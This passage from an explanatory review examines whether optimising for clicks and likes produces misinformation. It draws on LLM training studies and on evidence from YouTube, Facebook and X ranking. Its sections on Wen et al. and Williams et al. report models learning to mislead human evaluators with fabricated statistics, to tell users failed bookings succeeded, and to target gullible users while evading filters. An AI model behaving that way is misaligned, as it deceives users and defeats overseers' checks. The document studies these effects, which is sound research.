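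Llama's posts also won more likes after training, but fewer of them contained invented numbers. El and Zou conclude that optimising for competitive success "consistently erodes alignment". The Llama result contradicts "consistently", and it comes from the task that most resembles the website example. The experiments still support the weaker claim that such training can produce more falsehoods.

The paper reports an average rise of 71.1 per cent for social media disinformation, which obscures the exception. This figure is the mean of the relative changes, so Qwen's increase from a low starting rate has a large effect on it. The average rate itself rose by about half a percentage point, from 4.72 per cent for the untrained models to 5.23 per cent for the four trained versions.

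El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience defined by age, sex, education, income and place of residence. All four trained versions again won more likes. Only one, Qwen with text feedback, invented more numbers than its untrained version (4.79 per cent, up from 2.70 per cent).

In this second experiment, the untrained models' rates differ from those in the first, at 2.70 per cent for Qwen and 5.86 per cent for Llama. Neither audience had influenced those models, so the differences presumably come from fresh samples of posts. Llama's two untrained rates differ by 1.9 points, nearly as much as its 2.3-point fall after text feedback, so the fall could be chance. Even then, Llama gained likes without inventing more numbers. Qwen's 3.1-point rise is harder to attribute to chance, since its two untrained rates differ by only 1 point.

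A count of likes doesn't measure accuracy, so training on it could raise or lower accuracy, depending on what the audience enjoys and what the model already does. The untrained Llama inserted unsupported numbers almost five times as often as the untrained Qwen. Perhaps the characters liked some of this detail, but less than Llama supplied. This is a guess, though it fits the fact that the two models' rates were much closer after training. The website's owner could not safely assume that training on clicks would leave accuracy unchanged, but could not predict a decline either.

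### Whether likes rewarded the falsehoods

In the website example, the software publishes false stories because they get more clicks. El and Zou's results do not establish a similar link between falsehood and audience response, because they compare whole models and not the likes received by posts with and without invented numbers. Misrepresentation in Qwen's sales pitches rose from 0.91 to 1.43 per cent after rejection fine-tuning, even though its excess win rate was only 0.08 points. Some of the harm may therefore come from fine-tuning a model on its own output, whatever the audience prefers.

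A model trained on randomly chosen posts would help to separate the two causes, but *Moloch's Bargain* does not include one. *Characterizing AI Manipulation Risks in Brazilian YouTube Climate Discourse* (2025) makes a similar comparison for engagement, but not for accuracy. A model fine-tuned on the most-liked comments had an estimated engagement score of 7.25, against 2.20 for one fine-tuned on random comments, so the choice of training examples matters, at least for popularity.

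Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) do compare accuracy in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, the common method of training a model against a reward model. They gave a language model with 7 billion parameters questions about long passages, and it had to choose between two answers and argue for its choice. One reward model had learned from human judgements of such arguments, and another from votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the replies of two models. In a separate task, a different model wrote short programs and received a reward if they passed two simple tests.

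People then judged the results. For the reading task, 35 evaluators had three minutes per question and could consult the passage, but it was far too long to read in that time. They earned $3 for a correct judgement and $1.50 for a wrong one. For the programming task, ten students with programming experience had ten minutes per program.

| Task and reward | Change in human approval (points) | Wrong answers that evaluators accepted |
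|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of arguments | +6.0 | 41.0% before, 65.1% after |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 | 46.7% before, 70.2% after |
| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 | 29.6% before, 47.9% after |

Approval rose in all three cases, while the share of correct answers barely changed. After the model was trained on judgements of arguments, evaluators were wrong about 58.5 per cent of its answers, which is worse than chance.

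The untrained model also fabricated evidence, but some of it was irrelevant or made no sense. The trained model's fabrications were more convincing. In one case, it supported a wrong answer about academic publishing with invented economic statistics that convinced an evaluator. The trained model also contradicted itself less often when it argued for a wrong answer.

Wen and colleagues also trained a model by rewarding it for being correct. It gave more correct answers, and its wrong answers misled people far less often. This suggests that the flawed reward was the cause, since the same kind of training had a better effect with a better reward. The study is stronger evidence than *Moloch's Bargain* that rewarding approval can make false claims more persuasive, although its evaluators, unlike most people scrolling through headlines, were trying to find the right answer.

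Wen and colleagues tried to detect the misleading answers from the model's internal activity. Their detector did little better than guessing on models that had learned to mislead without anyone intending it, although a similar detector works almost perfectly on a model that researchers deliberately trained to write flawed programs.

### Lies for the users who reward them

Clicks come from the readers themselves, and a personalised site may have a good deal of data about them. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) studied this situation with simulated users. The researchers repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already had safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of its own conversations. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds.

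In one setting, a user asks the chatbot to book a ticket, but the booking tool fails and the user cannot see the error. The simulated users tended to give bad ratings when the chatbot mentioned the error, so it learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded. In another setting, users talked about problems such as drug use, and the chatbot learned to encourage them if that was what they wanted to hear.

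Williams and colleagues then reduced the share of users who rewarded such encouragement to 2 per cent. The chatbot learned to recognise these users from descriptions of their character, and it encouraged them while giving everyone else appropriate advice. If a news site behaved like this, its owner could check the front page that ordinary visitors see and find nothing wrong.

The trained models often scored about the same as before on standard tests for toxicity and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear), so these tests did not reliably reveal the change either. Mixing in ordinary safety examples, up to 75 per cent of the training data, improved the test scores but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour.

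Williams and colleagues also had GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, but in the booking task the chatbot switched to a subtler method. It tried to talk users out of the trip instead of claiming that failed bookings had succeeded. For instance, it asked whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather, a question that contains no false claim for a fact-checker to correct.

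Similar behaviour emerged in Google's Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters, so it was not limited to one model. But the researchers designed the vulnerable users to be gullible and to reward harmful advice. They acknowledge that one of their four settings is unrealistic, and they did not test real users because of the cost and the ethical problems. Their results show what a model can learn when some users reward lies, but not how many real users do so.

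Both 2024 studies used small models that newer ones have since replaced. A more capable model might find better ways to exploit its users, but it might also start with more robust safety training. Williams and colleagues expect stronger training methods to lead to better ways of exploiting users.

### Feedback without retraining

A website's owner could try to raise engagement without training a model, by showing it last week's posts with their engagement figures and asking for better ones. Pan and colleagues (2024) call the resulting problem in-context reward hacking, because the model changes its behaviour in response to text in its prompt while its parameters stay the same. Wan, Chen and colleagues (2026) report in *LCO* that Pan and colleagues found GPT-4's tweets became more toxic as it revised them for engagement.

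Wan and colleagues define in-context reward hacking using two scores that people could assign to a series of actions, one for helpfulness and one for safety. It occurs if, after several rounds of feedback, helpfulness is higher than after the first round but safety is lower. A model that writes one bad post and never changes is therefore not an example.

The researchers repeated the tweet task with four models and counted how often toxicity tended to rise over successive revisions. The table also shows the effect of two remedies. Goal Priority is a prompt that tells the model to put safety before the task. LCO, their own method, makes the model list specific constraints, write several candidates, and combine or rewrite them before choosing one.

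| Model | No remedy | Goal Priority | LCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 54.5% | 42.1% | 46.2% |
| GPT-4 | 76.0% | 70.0% | 36.7% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 68.8% | 35.0% | 42.9% |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 85.0% | 70.0% | 52.6% |

If revision had no effect on toxicity, about half of the runs would still drift upwards by chance, so these percentages should be compared with 50. GPT-3.5's 54.5 per cent is close to that level, though a test of the average trend found a significant increase. The effect is clearer in the other three models. None of them was new by 2026, so the results extend the original finding to other developers' models but not to the latest ones.

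Toxicity is also different from misinformation, since an insulting post about a real event may be entirely accurate. The tweet experiment did not measure accuracy. It is relevant to the website because it shows that repeated feedback can produce a harmful side effect even without training, so the website's owner cannot avoid the problem just by not training the model.

### Instructions to stay truthful

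The simplest remedy is to tell the model not to publish anything false. El and Zou did this in all three of their tasks, and Qwen still invented more numbers after training than before. Every version of the model received the instruction, so the experiment can't show how much worse the results would have been without it.

The way the training examples were chosen may explain why the instruction was not enough. The characters saw only the two posts, not the article, so they could not tell which post was faithful to it. When they preferred a post with an invented number, the model learned from that post, so some of the training examples showed it how to violate the instruction still in its prompt.

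In the tweet task, Goal Priority, which concerns safety more broadly, nearly halved the rate for Qwen2.5-72B but lowered GPT-4's only from 76 to 70 per cent. The more elaborate LCO worked better than Goal Priority for GPT-4 and Llama but worse for the other two models. With LCO, none of the four models showed a statistically significant rise in toxicity.

*Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), a study with human participants and newer models, offers some support for truthfulness instructions. Models argued either for or against conspiracy theories. The researchers detected no difference in how persuasive the two sides were when the model had no truthfulness constraint. When they told the model to use only truthful arguments, it was less effective at promoting conspiracies than at refuting them.

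The same study tested Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 and Grok 4 with their default safety settings and prompts that explicitly allowed them to invent evidence. Claude, Gemini and Grok all shifted people's beliefs substantially in both directions. Built-in safeguards may therefore not be enough if the owner's prompt allows fabrication.

Nobody had trained these models on the participants' reactions. So an instruction can make a model less persuasive when the model argues for falsehoods, but become less effective once training rewards popular posts regardless of accuracy. An owner could try to prevent this by removing unfaithful posts before selecting the popular ones. El and Zou suggest using their checks during training in a similar way, but warn that individual checks cannot catch every kind of misbehaviour. The chatbot that talked users out of their trips is an example of misbehaviour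 that such checks can miss.

### Quality that rises and then falls

Most of these experiments compare a model before and after optimisation, so they can't show whether less optimisation would have helped. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* measured the stages in between. Human ratings would have been too expensive, so the researchers used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. It labelled 100,000 pairs of replies, and they trained smaller reward models to imitate its choices. They then optimised language models against the smaller reward models and used the gold model to measure true quality.

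They measured the amount of optimisation by the KL divergence, a statistical measure of how far a model's outputs have moved from those of the original model. If d is the square root of the KL divergence and R is the improvement in the gold score, the fitted curves are:

- R = d(α − βd) for best-of-n sampling, in which the model writes n replies and the imitation picks one
- R = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning

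The constants α and β depend on the reward model. In the best-of-n curve, α is the initial rate of improvement and β determines how quickly that rate falls. True quality peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. With reinforcement learning, quality peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to its starting level at about 2.7 times that distance. The reinforcement learning curve is probably inaccurate for very small d, where its slope approaches infinity.

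For best-of-n, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n. The table below uses this formula with invented constants, α = 1 and β = 0.25.

| Replies to choose from (n) | KL divergence | d | Improvement in true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 148 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

Most of the benefit comes from the first ten replies, and it declines slowly after the peak. With these constants, a site that published the best of 60,000 drafts would get a worse article than one that chose from ten, but a better one than its first draft.

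The rise and fall resembles what the theoretical models of incomplete proxies predict. The researchers proposed the best-of-n curve after seeing results for up to 1,000 replies, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger reward models had a smaller β, so quality fell more slowly. Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. A larger writing model gained less from optimisation but reached its peak at almost the same KL divergence, though the researchers tried only two sizes.

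The reinforcement learning curve suggests that collecting new feedback during training would help. If developers cover the distance d in k equal stages and train a new reward model at each stage, final quality increases by βd log k under the formula. This assumes that α and β stay the same at every stage, which the researchers did not test.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) qualifies these results. It examines methods that train a language model on preferences without a separate reward model, and it measures quality by GPT-4's preferences. The reinforcement learning curve fits there too, but a quadratic in d fits about equally well. The evidence that quality rises and then falls is therefore stronger than the evidence for any exact formula.

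The 2022 experiments also left open how the outcome depends on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive an upper limit on the improvement:

σ√(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

Here K is the permitted KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons in the training data, σ is the standard deviation of true quality, and p is the share of all possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The second term arises because M comparisons can involve at most 2M different responses and provide no information about the rest, and because the expected quality of the best of m random draws from a normal distribution is at most σ√(2 log m) above average. This limit applies to every method of building the reward model.

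The limit rises slowly with more data. Between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, √(log M) increases by only 40 per cent. Aouad and colleagues tested this range with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and imitations of up to 4 billion. The best true score followed √(log M) closely, although log M fitted almost as well for the smallest imitation. They recommend setting K in proportion to the logarithm of the amount of relevant data, so an owner who collects 500 times as many ratings should only about double the permitted KL divergence.

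In all three papers, a model defines true quality. The experiments cannot detect any error that the gold model shares with its imitations, so quality as people would judge it could start to fall earlier than the curves indicate. The 2022 paper also notes that what people choose when they compare replies can differ from what they really want. Wen and colleagues' evaluators, who approved of invented statistics, are an example.

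### Simulated readers and real ones

Simulating the audience makes these experiments possible. Twenty simulated readers can compare thousands of posts at little cost, and researchers don't have to show real people harmful advice or false news. They can also give the same model different audiences, which is how El and Zou found that the effect on disinformation depends on who is reading.

However, their 20 characters, who include Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz* and an embittered actor from the film *Galaxy Quest*, are not a typical news audience. All of them rely on the same language model, and El and Zou acknowledge that it may be biased towards posts that resemble its own style. The likes may partly measure this resemblance.

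El and Zou tested one result on people. They showed 38 participants pairs of product descriptions, one by the untrained Llama and one by Llama after text feedback. The participants preferred the trained model's description in 520 of 925 choices, or 56.2 per cent, close to the 55.9 per cent in the simulation. The statistical test overstates the certainty of this result because it treated all 925 choices as independent, although each person made about 25 of them. The trial covered only sales pitches, not the trained models' social media posts, and did not test whether people prefer the descriptions that contain false claims.

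Unlike the film characters played by a language model, real readers may know that a story is wrong, see a correction the next day, or stop visiting a site that has misled them. El and Zou suggest that people who penalise fabricated information could reduce misinformation. Readers could also make it worse if a shocking falsehood attracts them more than it attracts the model.

Simulated audiences would be realistic if software chose what people buy or read. El and Zou expect that AI assistants may increasingly select products for their users, and the same could happen with news. A site would then compete to be selected by a language model, much as in the experiment. While people still choose what to click, a simulation can show how a model adapts to an audience's preferences, but the researchers have to supply those preferences.

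## Evidence from news sites and social media ranking

Social media companies have real audiences, and several have changed what their ranking systems maximise. Because these systems mostly rank what other people have written, they are evidence about the version of the website example in which software selects stories, and only indirectly about software that writes them.

### YouTube and Facebook change their measures

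Before 2012, YouTube designed its search and suggestions to produce views. In a post to creators that September, YouTube (2012) announced that it now favoured videos that increased the total time a viewer spent watching, including time spent on later videos. The old system had rewarded videos that attracted clicks, and YouTube joked in the post about suggestive thumbnails. YouTube changed its suggested videos first and its search results later, according to Adweek's *YouTube Puts More Focus On Time Watched Over Views*.

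In this post, YouTube itself says that clicks failed as a measure because people opened videos and then abandoned them. The post does not mention accuracy. Watch time penalises a video that disappoints people at once, but it may not penalise a false documentary, because someone who believes it may watch to the end. YouTube took longer viewing as a sign that people were happier, so watch time was also a proxy, and creators were already trying to game it. Some shortened their videos to raise the percentage that viewers finished, while others lengthened them to collect more minutes. YouTube told them that neither would reliably work, because it counted the whole viewing session.

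The company later changed its measures again. A spokeswoman told Fortune (2019) that the recommendation system had focused on "satisfaction" since 2016, measured by viewer surveys, shares, likes and dislikes. Unnamed sources described two newer measures: total time on the site and "quality watch time".

Blank and Xu (2016) explained in *More Articles You Want to Spend Time Viewing* that Facebook had begun to count the time people spent reading a post because likes, clicks, comments and shares did not fully capture what mattered to them. For example, people wanted to see sad news from a friend even if they didn't react to it. In January 2018 Facebook shifted its focus from time spent to engagement such as comments, as Axios reported in *Facebook chooses friends over publishers* (2018). Mosseri (2018), the head of News Feed, wrote in *Bringing People Closer Together* that the system would predict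 which posts people would want to discuss with their friends and show those higher up. It would continue to demote posts that begged for comments.

The company called its new measure "meaningful social interactions". Hagey and Horwitz (2021), in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, describe the formula from internal documents. A like was worth 1 point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text was worth 5, and a significant comment was worth 30. The formula then multiplied these points by a factor that depended on whether the people involved were friends, members of the same group or strangers. As they describe it, the formula did not distinguish angry comments from friendly ones.

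### Outrage and reshares on Facebook

Later in 2018, the head of the publisher BuzzFeed complained to Facebook that the new ranking rewarded divisive posts. One BuzzFeed post about things that white people say had received 16,000 comments, many from people criticising BuzzFeed or arguing about race. BuzzFeed's articles on animals and self-care did badly. He said that junk science also did well now, and that his staff felt pressure to "make bad content or underperform". BuzzFeed had lost traffic after the change and had a commercial interest in complaining, but Facebook's own researchers collected similar reports from political parties. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the change had raised the share of its posts that were negative from 50 to 80 per cent.

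In Immorlica and colleagues' model of competing creators, quality rises with trickery, but BuzzFeed's staff reported that quality suffered. Political parties and publishers wrote these posts themselves after working out what Facebook rewarded, so this is mainly an adversarial failure in Manheim and Garrabrant's scheme.

The complaints are mostly about anger, but Facebook staff also wrote in internal memos that misinformation was "inordinately prevalent among reshares", which the new formula weighted heavily. The memos don't establish how much misinformation the 2018 change added. Facebook's later tests are better evidence. One component of the system promoted posts that people further along a chain of reshares were likely to comment on or share again. When engineers reduced this component for civic and health topics, less false content spread, and Facebook adopted the change for those topics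 in spring 2020. Because the engineers altered one component and observed the result, the tests support a causal link, although Hagey and Horwitz give no figures for the size of the effect.

The 2018 change also had benefits. According to one memo, posts shared by close friends and relatives were more trustworthy, and users found them more meaningful. Hagey and Horwitz report that the emphasis on comments and reshares outweighed these gains. In repeated surveys that summer, many users said the quality of their feeds had fallen.

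### How X adds up predicted reactions

X, formerly Twitter, published much of its recommendation code in March 2023, so outsiders can examine its formula directly. Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, rebuilt the part that scores tweets. For each user, the system collects about 1,500 candidate tweets, and a neural network predicts how likely the user is to react to each one in various ways. The score is a weighted sum of these predictions:

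S = Σ wₖpₖ

Here pₖ is the predicted probability of reaction k, and wₖ is its weight. The published weights include 13.5 for a reply, 1 for a retweet and 0.5 for a like. The list had no weight for quote tweets, in which a user reposts a tweet with a comment, so Li and Gao gave them a weight of 2.

Because the score is a weighted sum, one reaction can substitute for another at a fixed rate. Raising the probability of a like by 27 percentage points adds as much to the score as raising the probability of a reply by one point. Li and Gao call this "engagement fungibility". They regard replies and quotes as thoughtful because people have to write something, and likes and retweets as instant because they take one click. A tweet that people would like without reading can therefore score as high as one they would discuss.

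They tested this idea on 40 million election tweets from May to November 2024. They labelled a tweet low-credibility if it linked only to sites on a list of unreliable publishers, and high-credibility if it linked only to listed mainstream outlets. Only 2.2 per cent of tweets qualified for either label. Among tweets with the same total engagement, low-credibility ones received an average of 1.6 replies and 3.7 retweets, against 2.1 and 3.2 for high-credibility ones. The two groups received almost the same number of likes. Replies made up 33.0 per cent of engagement (replies, retweets and quotes, but not likes) for low-credibility tweets and 46.4 per cent for high-credibility ones.

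The weights limit how far likes and retweets can make up for a lack of replies. Even if the network is certain that a tweet will be liked and retweeted, the two predictions add only 1.5 points to its score, the same as 11 percentage points of reply probability. In the matched tweets, the rebuilt network predicted a reply with a probability of 23.8 per cent for low-credibility tweets and 28.2 per cent for the others. At a weight of 13.5, this difference lowers the average low-credibility tweet's score by about 0.59 points. Its higher predicted likes and retweets add back only about 0.03 points. Likes and retweets therefore make up for little of the difference on average, though they can matter more for individual tweets with few predicted replies.

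Among the labelled original tweets that Li and Gao used to check their simulation, those from unreliable sources received on average a third as many impressions as those from mainstream outlets. This is consistent with their claim that unreliable sources get more exposure than they would if the system required thoughtful reactions.

They support the more general claim in their title with earlier research, especially *The spread of true and false news online* by Vosoughi, Roy and Aral (2018), which reported that false news spread faster, farther and more broadly than true news. Researchers have usually explained this by the novelty of false stories and the emotions they arouse. That would support the assumption in the website example that falsehoods attract people. But as Li and Gao point out, researchers cannot use records of what spread to separate the effect of people's choices from that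 of the ranking system.

### Requiring replies before amplification

Li and Gao's remedy is a gate that multiplies the score by a number between 0 and 1:

gated score = S × σ((T − θ)/c)

T is the part of the score that comes from predicted replies and quotes, θ is a threshold, and c determines how gradually the gate opens. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) rises smoothly from 0 to 1 and equals 0.5 when T = θ.

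Suppose two tweets each score 2.2. The first gets 1.0 from thoughtful reactions and 1.2 from instant ones, while the second gets 2.0 and 0.2. If θ is 2 and c is 0.5, the gate multiplies the first score by 0.12 and the second by 0.5. The tweets tied under the sum, but with the gate they score 0.26 and 1.10.

To estimate the effect, Li and Gao simulated the spread of 5,000 labelled tweets, half of them low-credibility, and changed only the scoring rule. The exposure gap in the table is the average number of times the system shows a low-credibility tweet minus the average for a high-credibility one. For scale, the system shows a tweet with a median score about 101 times.

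| Scoring rule | Change in exposure gap |
|---|---|
| Gate on predicted replies and quotes | −37.8 |
| Instant reactions only multiply the thoughtful part | −16.1 |
| Penalty for a high ratio of instant to thoughtful reactions | −2.6 |
| Weighted sum, reply weight halved | +1.5 |
| Weighted sum, X's 2026 weights | +0.8 (not statistically significant) |

Li and Gao describe any negative change as a narrowing of the gap. But tweets from unreliable sources were already behind those from mainstream sources in the labelled sample, so for tweets like these the gate would widen the gap.

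Changing the weights worked poorly. Of 2,083 combinations, 74.3 per cent made the gap worse, and only 1 per cent achieved at least half the gate's improvement. The best one put all the weight on quotes, which would make X's feed quite different. X has since cut the weight of a reply from 13.5 to 5, but the last row of the table suggests that this made little difference to unreliable sources.

One of these results does not fit Li and Gao's explanation well. If the main problem were likes standing in for replies, removing likes and retweets from the sum should have achieved most of the gate's improvement, but it achieved only 6.9 per cent. The gate also sharply reduces the score of any tweet with few predicted replies, so it magnifies differences that a sum would count only in proportion. A placebo gate that required likes and retweets instead improved the gap by 12.1 less than the real gate,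 so it appears to have kept about two-thirds of the effect. Li and Gao emphasise that the two gates demote opposite kinds of tweets, which supports their explanation for part of the improvement. The rest probably comes from mainstream outlets having more predicted engagement of every kind.

The overall effect is modest. With a threshold of 2, low-credibility tweets' share of exposure falls by 8.1 per cent in relative terms. The top-scoring 10 per cent of tweets remain the same, because the gate mostly reorders the middle of the ranking. This does not reduce engagement in the simulation, although the estimate comes from the same network that predicts the reactions.

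The gate also doesn't detect falsehood. A language model rated the claims in 400 labelled tweets, and the gate demoted the misleading ones slightly less than the rest. Li and Gao checked this against Community Notes, X's crowd-sourced fact-checks. Tweets with a note, nearly all of them rated misleading, relied less on instant reactions than similar tweets without one, so the gate would demote them slightly less. A site owner who adopted the gate might therefore publish fewer unreliable sources without publishing fewer false claims. Adding a text classifier with a small weight pushed misleading tweets down further, but Li and Gao trained it on only those 400 tweets and call it a proof of concept.

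The simulation holds users and authors fixed, but authors would probably respond to a new rule. Li and Gao argue that the gate is harder to manipulate because replies take effort to fake. That argument is less convincing now that language models can write replies. Publishers can also provoke genuine replies, as they did after Facebook decided that comments were more meaningful than likes.

Research on Reddit also suggests that comments are an unreliable sign of quality. *Examining Algorithmic Curation on Social Media* (Chan, Choi and colleagues, 2025) followed 10,000 posts on the site's main popularity feed. A post with twice as many comments as another had 92 per cent higher odds of still being in the top 50 two minutes later. Posts at the top also had a larger proportion of comments that were toxic or had been removed by moderators. The study did not measure misinformation, and its regressions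 cannot show that Reddit's formula favours hostile discussions, but many comments on successful posts are evidently not thoughtful.

### Clicks, likes and extreme articles

Companies rarely let outsiders experiment with their ranking systems, so some researchers build small ones. In *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization*, D'Ignazi, Fraxanet and colleagues (2026) showed lists of ten articles about the same event, from outlets across the political spectrum, to 1,534 people in the United States. Each person clicked on one article and could then like or share it. These choices changed the order of the list for later participants.

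In one condition, everyone saw the same ranking and only clicks counted. In the other, people on the left, centre and right had separate rankings, and an article that someone clicked and then liked or shared gained 101 points instead of 1. In the second condition, left- and right-leaning participants clicked about 20 per cent more often on extreme articles from their own side. Clicks on centrist news fell by about 15 to 20 per cent.

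A preliminary experiment with 432 people helps to explain this. Participants with extreme views liked or shared about half of the articles they clicked, compared with 30 to 40 per cent for moderates. When a ranking gives a large bonus to likes and shares, the most partisan readers have more influence over what everyone in their group sees. People click more on articles near the top, so the partisan readers' choices spread to others.

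The ranking by clicks alone instead raised centrist articles to an average position of 2.4 out of 10, while extreme-left and extreme-right articles averaged 6.0 and 7.7. Optimising clicks did not favour extreme content in this setting, possibly because everyone shared one list, so partisans on each side had to compete with everybody else. The experiment changed personalisation and the bonus together, so only the researchers' simulations can separate their effects. In those simulations, personalisation had the stronger effect.

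This is at best indirect evidence about misinformation, because an extreme article can be accurate and a centrist outlet can publish falsehoods. It is more direct evidence that the choice of measure changes which articles rank highest, even when the articles and the kind of readers stay the same.

A follow-up study, *A Unified Choice Model of News Selection* (D'Ignazi, Starnini and colleagues, 2026), tested the effect of visible like and share counts. The researchers assigned these counts at random, so they gave no information about the articles. Even so, the articles showing the most likes received 21 per cent of clicks, and those showing the fewest received 7.2 per cent. Some of the clicks on a popular story are therefore a response to its earlier popularity. A site owner who treats clicks as a measure of readers' interest will overestimate interest in stories that happened to become popular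 early.

Readers may also dislike what they react to. According to Li and Gao, a 2025 audit of X by Milli and colleagues found that the platform's ranking amplified divisive content that users said they did not want. This resembles the website example in that people's reactions differ from their stated wishes, though again, divisive content is not necessarily false.

### A chronological feed with more untrustworthy content

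*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment on Facebook and Instagram that found the opposite of what the website example would suggest. The researchers worked with Meta, Facebook's parent company, during the 2020 US election. They randomly assigned consenting users either to the usual ranked feed or to one that showed the newest posts first. The figures in the table come from the research team's press release, which appeared in Scimex's *Facebook and Instagram 'echo chambers' may not be driving our political polarisation*.

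| Content | Platform | Average share of feed | Change under chronological feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrustworthy sources | Facebook | 2.6% | +68.8% |
| Untrustworthy sources | Instagram | 1.3% | +22.1% |
| Political content | Facebook | 13.5% | +15.2% |
| Political content | Instagram | 5.3% | +4.8% |
| Uncivil content | Facebook | 3.2% | −43% |
| Uncivil content | Instagram | 1.6% | No decrease |

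If 2.6 per cent is the share of untrustworthy posts in the ranked feed, the chronological feed raised it to about 4.4 per cent. People with the chronological feed also spent about a fifth less time on the platforms, so the total number of untrustworthy posts they saw would have risen by less than 68.8 per cent. If they read posts at the same speed, the rise on Facebook would be about a third. The fall in uncivil content fits the complaints about anger on Facebook better than the complaints about misinformation.

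Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, object that the ranked feed was not operating normally. Around the election, Meta made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes, some of which made unreliable news less visible. Using another Meta dataset, they found that the share of news views going to untrustworthy sources fell by about 24 per cent after election day. They conclude that the emergency measures may explain a considerable part of the difference between the two feeds.

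A rough calculation suggests that the emergency measures do not account for all of the difference between the feeds. The share of untrustworthy content was 40.9 per cent lower in the ranked feed than in the chronological one, which is the 68.8 per cent increase expressed the other way round. If the measures had lowered the ranked feed's share by 24 per cent throughout the experiment, the normal feed would still have been about 22 per cent below the chronological one. The drop that Bagchi and colleagues measured began on 3 November, almost halfway through the experiment. The calculation is only a guide, because the two studies define untrustworthy sources differently and a surge in election misinformation could have hidden part of the measures' effect.

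The experiment also did not test pure engagement ranking, because Facebook had been adding other criteria for years. In January 2018, for instance, Mosseri (2018) announced in *News Feed FYI* that the feed would prioritise news sources that users rated as trustworthy. The result refutes the claim that a ranked feed must show more misinformation than an unranked one, but it does not show what Facebook's engagement formula would do without those other criteria. A chronological feed also uses a measure, recency, which may favour accounts that post constantly.

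In a related experiment, the same project removed reshared posts from people's Facebook feeds. Content from untrustworthy sources fell by 30.6 per cent, as Facebook's internal memos would suggest. But the share of political news fell by more than half, and participants knew less about the news afterwards. Guess pointed out that reshared posts come from trustworthy sources even more often than from untrustworthy ones. So removing a channel that carries misinformation can leave readers less informed, which is the opposite of what the owner in the website example wants.

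None of these changes noticeably affected people's political attitudes within three months. *Untrustworthy sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020* (Bergeron-Boutin, Nyhan and colleagues, 2026) later reported a more direct test. It found that average users saw relatively little from sources that repeatedly publish misinformation, and that a small group saw most of it. Cutting this exposure by about 70 per cent for several months had no measurable effect on any of the many outcomes the researchers had specified in advance. This is good evidence against large short-term effects on the average participant. It is weaker evidence about the few people who see the most misinformation, and the experiment could not detect a slow loss of trust in the platform itself, which is the harm the website's owner would eventually suffer.

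### Who chose the falsehoods

Facebook's ranking helped false stories spread, but people wrote them. Those people may have been responding to the ranking, as the political parties were.

Some publishers write falsehoods purely for money. Mosseri wrote in 2018 that Facebook had spent the previous year trying to destroy the economic incentive for spammers to produce fake news and clickbait. A fabricated story earns a content farm the money it wants, so the farm's instructions to its writers contain no mistake. The farm exploits a flaw in the metric used by Facebook or the advertiser.

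Websites that publish AI-written articles to earn advertising income may or may not be examples of specification gaming. If the owner asks a language model for a false story, it is not specification gaming, because the owner chose the falsehood and the model only made it cheaper to produce. It would be specification gaming if the owner asked only for traffic and the system learned from visitor numbers to invent stories. Some cases fall in between, such as a site where a model writes ten headlines and software keeps the one with the most clicks, even if it is the only false one.

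Even a reliable count of AI-written sites would not separate these cases. To do that, one would need to see each site's prompts, its training data, or at least whether its articles became less accurate as it collected more data on visitors. The experiment in *Moloch's Bargain* is the closest evidence so far of a model learning to write falsehoods from an audience's reactions, but its audience was simulated.

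### Whether anything was misspecified

A critic could argue that platforms want engagement and get it, so nothing was misspecified and the fault lies in their incentives. Facebook earned nearly all of its $86 billion revenue in 2020 by selling its users' attention to advertisers. Hagey and Horwitz report that the company made its 2018 change partly because comments, likes and reshares had been declining, a motive it did not publicise. In 2020, an employee proposed extending the successful fix for civic and health content to other topics. According to her notes, Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, was willing to test the extension but would not launch it if there was "a material tradeoff" with meaningful social interactions. Bagchi and colleagues report that some employees said Facebook withdrew its emergency election measures for the sake of growth.

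This is strong evidence that Facebook knowingly accepted some of the harm, but it doesn't show that engagement was the company's final goal. At the end of January 2018, executives acknowledged that changes to the feed had reduced the time people spent on Facebook by roughly 5 per cent (Fortune, 2018), and Zuckerberg said that the business would be stronger in the long term. In an internal training video, an employee warned that people would probably leave the app if it was bad for them. The company, too, was therefore using engagement as a proxy for the long-term success of its business.

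Zuckerberg's condition seems harder to justify if the measure was only a proxy. The proposal was meant to correct a fault in how Facebook counted meaningful interactions, yet he would judge it by whether that same count fell. Some fall was likely, since reshares of false stories had been adding to the total. A manager who cared only about long-term profit would have asked instead whether users would stay and advertisers would keep paying. But in August 2018 the count mostly improved the number of people who used Facebook each day, so Zuckerberg may have had good commercial reasons to protect it.

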